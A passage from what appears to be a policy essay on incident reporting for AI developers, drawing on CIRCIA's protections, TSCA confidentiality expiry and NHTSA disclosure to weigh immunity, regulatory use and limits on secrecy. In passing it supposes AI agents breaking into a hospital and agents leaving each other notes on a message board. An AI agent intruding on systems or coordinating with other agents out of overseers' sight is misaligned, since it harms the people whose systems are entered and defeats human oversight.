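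| Attack method | The agency, other developers and the makers of any flawed software | Once they have fixed the weakness |
| Causes and failed safeguards | The agency and vetted investigators; other developers, without the company's name | After a fixed period, unless the company justifies a longer one |
| Model design and training data | The agency, if it asks | Only if the company's claim to secrecy lapses |

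The fourth row is the hardest to apply. Other developers may guess whose agent was involved, particularly if the information in the first row is already public. Delay helps more than anonymity because an explanation of a failure in last year's model is less useful to a competitor.

### How CIRCIA protects a report

A law can let more people read a report if it limits what they may do with it. CIRCIA protects reports in four ways, set out in the U.S. Code section *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*.

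Reports are exempt from FOIA, and Congress cited the exemption by number, which it failed to do in the TREAD Act. Reports are also exempt from state and local open-records and open-meetings laws.

Federal, state, local and tribal governments may not use information obtained "solely" through a company's report to CISA to regulate that company or bring an enforcement action against it. This restriction doesn't apply to regulators that let companies meet their reporting rules by reporting to CISA. Agencies may also use the reports when they write general cybersecurity rules.

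**Lawsuits.** Nobody can sue a company for filing a report. The report cannot serve as evidence, and neither can drafts and notes the company created only to prepare it. The company's logs, emails and other records do not have this protection, even if they contain the same facts.

After a serious breach, a company's lawyers often commission the inquiry, which can make its findings privileged, meaning confidential between lawyer and client. Showing the findings to an outsider normally ends that privilege. Under CIRCIA, reporting them to CISA does not, so a company can give CISA its best account of the causes without making it available to people who sue the company.

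Federal officials may use the reports only for listed purposes, such as finding threats and flaws, responding to a specific danger of death, injury or serious economic harm, and prosecuting crimes that arise from the incident. CISA must check each report immediately for links to a continuing threat, then send anonymised warnings and defensive advice to those who can use them. No state AI law requires the office that receives reports to send such warnings or advice.

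CIRCIA also rewards companies for answering before they are subpoenaed. If CISA believes a company has failed to report, CISA may ask it for information, and the U.S. Code gives the answer the same protection as a timely report. If the company does not cooperate, CISA can issue a subpoena, and it may pass information obtained by subpoena to prosecutors and regulators.

There is no evidence yet on whether these protections make companies more candid, because companies do not have to report to CISA until its rule takes effect. For now, only federal civilian agencies do. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024, missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and sent a final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. The rule was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino. The text is not public, and companies can still lobby the White House over who must report and what counts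 as an incident, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). Once the rule takes effect, companies will have 72 hours to report an incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

### Immunity and accountability

CIRCIA's protections suit its purpose because the company that reports is normally the one that hackers attacked. Congress called it a "victim." A frontier developer whose weights have been stolen is in the same position, so there is little reason to let its report be used against it.

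A developer whose agents broke into a hospital is in a different position, because it caused the harm. If Congress copied CIRCIA without changes, regulators could not use the developer's report of the intrusion to make it secure its test environments. Representative Moran's bill comes close to this, since it would protect reports of both kinds of event.

The best argument for immunity is that without it, companies may withhold the most useful part of a report, because it is also the most damaging. An honest answer to "had you seen this before?" can establish negligence. But immunity also weakens the incentive to prevent the next incident for the companies with the most to confess. And the evidence that immunity encourages candour comes mainly from individual pilots and controllers, not companies.

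Keeping the report out of court does little harm to an injured person who knows that the incident happened, because her lawyers can still demand the logs and question the engineers. If the report is also entirely secret, she may never learn of the incident. A law that shields reports from lawsuits therefore needs to require publication of the basic facts, which the Moran bill does not do.

A ban on regulatory use has a bigger drawback, since one of the main reasons to tell a regulator anything is that it can demand a repair. The ban also raises a question about leads. If a report mentions a message board where AI agents had been leaving each other notes, a regulator who reads it knows which server logs to demand. CIRCIA's text doesn't settle whether those logs would count as information obtained "solely" through the report. If a court held that they did, an enforcement agency might be safer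 not reading the reports.

When a developer's own model causes an incident, a narrower limit on the use of its report would preserve most of the benefit. The regulator could use the report to order a repair, stop a test or start an inquiry, but could not use the company's own statements to fine it for the incident. It could still fine the company based on records and witnesses, and impose a separate, larger fine for concealment.

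Protection should also depend on honesty. CIRCIA protects a company from lawsuits over a report only if the report complies with the law. An AI law could withdraw every protection from a report that the company knew to be false or incomplete, like Cruise's first account of its robotaxi crash.

Protecting employees is a separate matter. Barring a company from punishing an engineer who admits a mistake takes nothing away from the people the mistake harmed, and there is better evidence that this protection works.

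### Keeping secrecy within limits

A law can permit secrecy but make it hard to claim and keep, first by requiring companies to give a reason. Under CIRCIA, a company only has to designate its report as proprietary for the law to treat it that way. An AI office could instead treat the basic facts as public and require the company to mark any other passage it wants withheld, with a sentence explaining how publication would cause harm. Companies would probably mark less if they had to write these reasons.

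The second step is to set an end date for confidentiality. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the main US chemicals law, a company's confidentiality claim expires after ten years unless the company renews it and justifies it again at least 30 days before the deadline. The EPA sends a notice 60 days before the claim expires and has said it may release the information without further warning if the company doesn't renew. The first claims were due to expire in June 2026, according to Keller and Heckman, so there is little evidence yet of how many companies renew or how strictly the EPA reviews their reasons.

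If confidentiality claims expire, a company has to act to keep its information secret, and information that nobody cares to protect becomes public by default. Without expiry, an outsider who wants a document has to ask for it and perhaps sue. For the identity of a chemical, the ten years run from the first approved claim by any company, so a competitor's later claim does not restart the period. A similar rule would suit an AI failure that several developers report one after another.

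Ten years of confidentiality would be far too long for AI reports. Developers replace their leading models within months, and an explanation of why a model failed loses most of its commercial value once that model is replaced. One year, renewable for a stated reason, would be enough for most reports. A report describing an attack method that still works might need several renewals, and the office should then ask why nobody has fixed the flaw.

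Outsiders need the right to challenge a redaction, and the office needs a deadline for answering. Companies already had to justify their confidentiality claims to the EPA, but groups that sued the agency allege that it still redacted too much information about risks and left its public files incomplete.

Some facts about incidents should never be confidential. Embarrassment at having contributed to a death, for example, does not make a company's role in it a trade secret. NHTSA makes reports of deaths and injuries public unless a company wins an exception. An AI law could do the same without allowing exceptions, removing only details that identify the victims.

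The office should publish totals, broken down by kind of event and by how close each event came to causing harm. With so few developers, it may have to combine categories or quarters when a figure would expose one company's confidential report. It should also publish how many times it asked a company about a suspected missing report, how many subpoenas it issued, and what share of secrecy claims it refused, so the public can see whether it is checking that companies comply. CIRCIA requires CISA to publish the first two of these figures.
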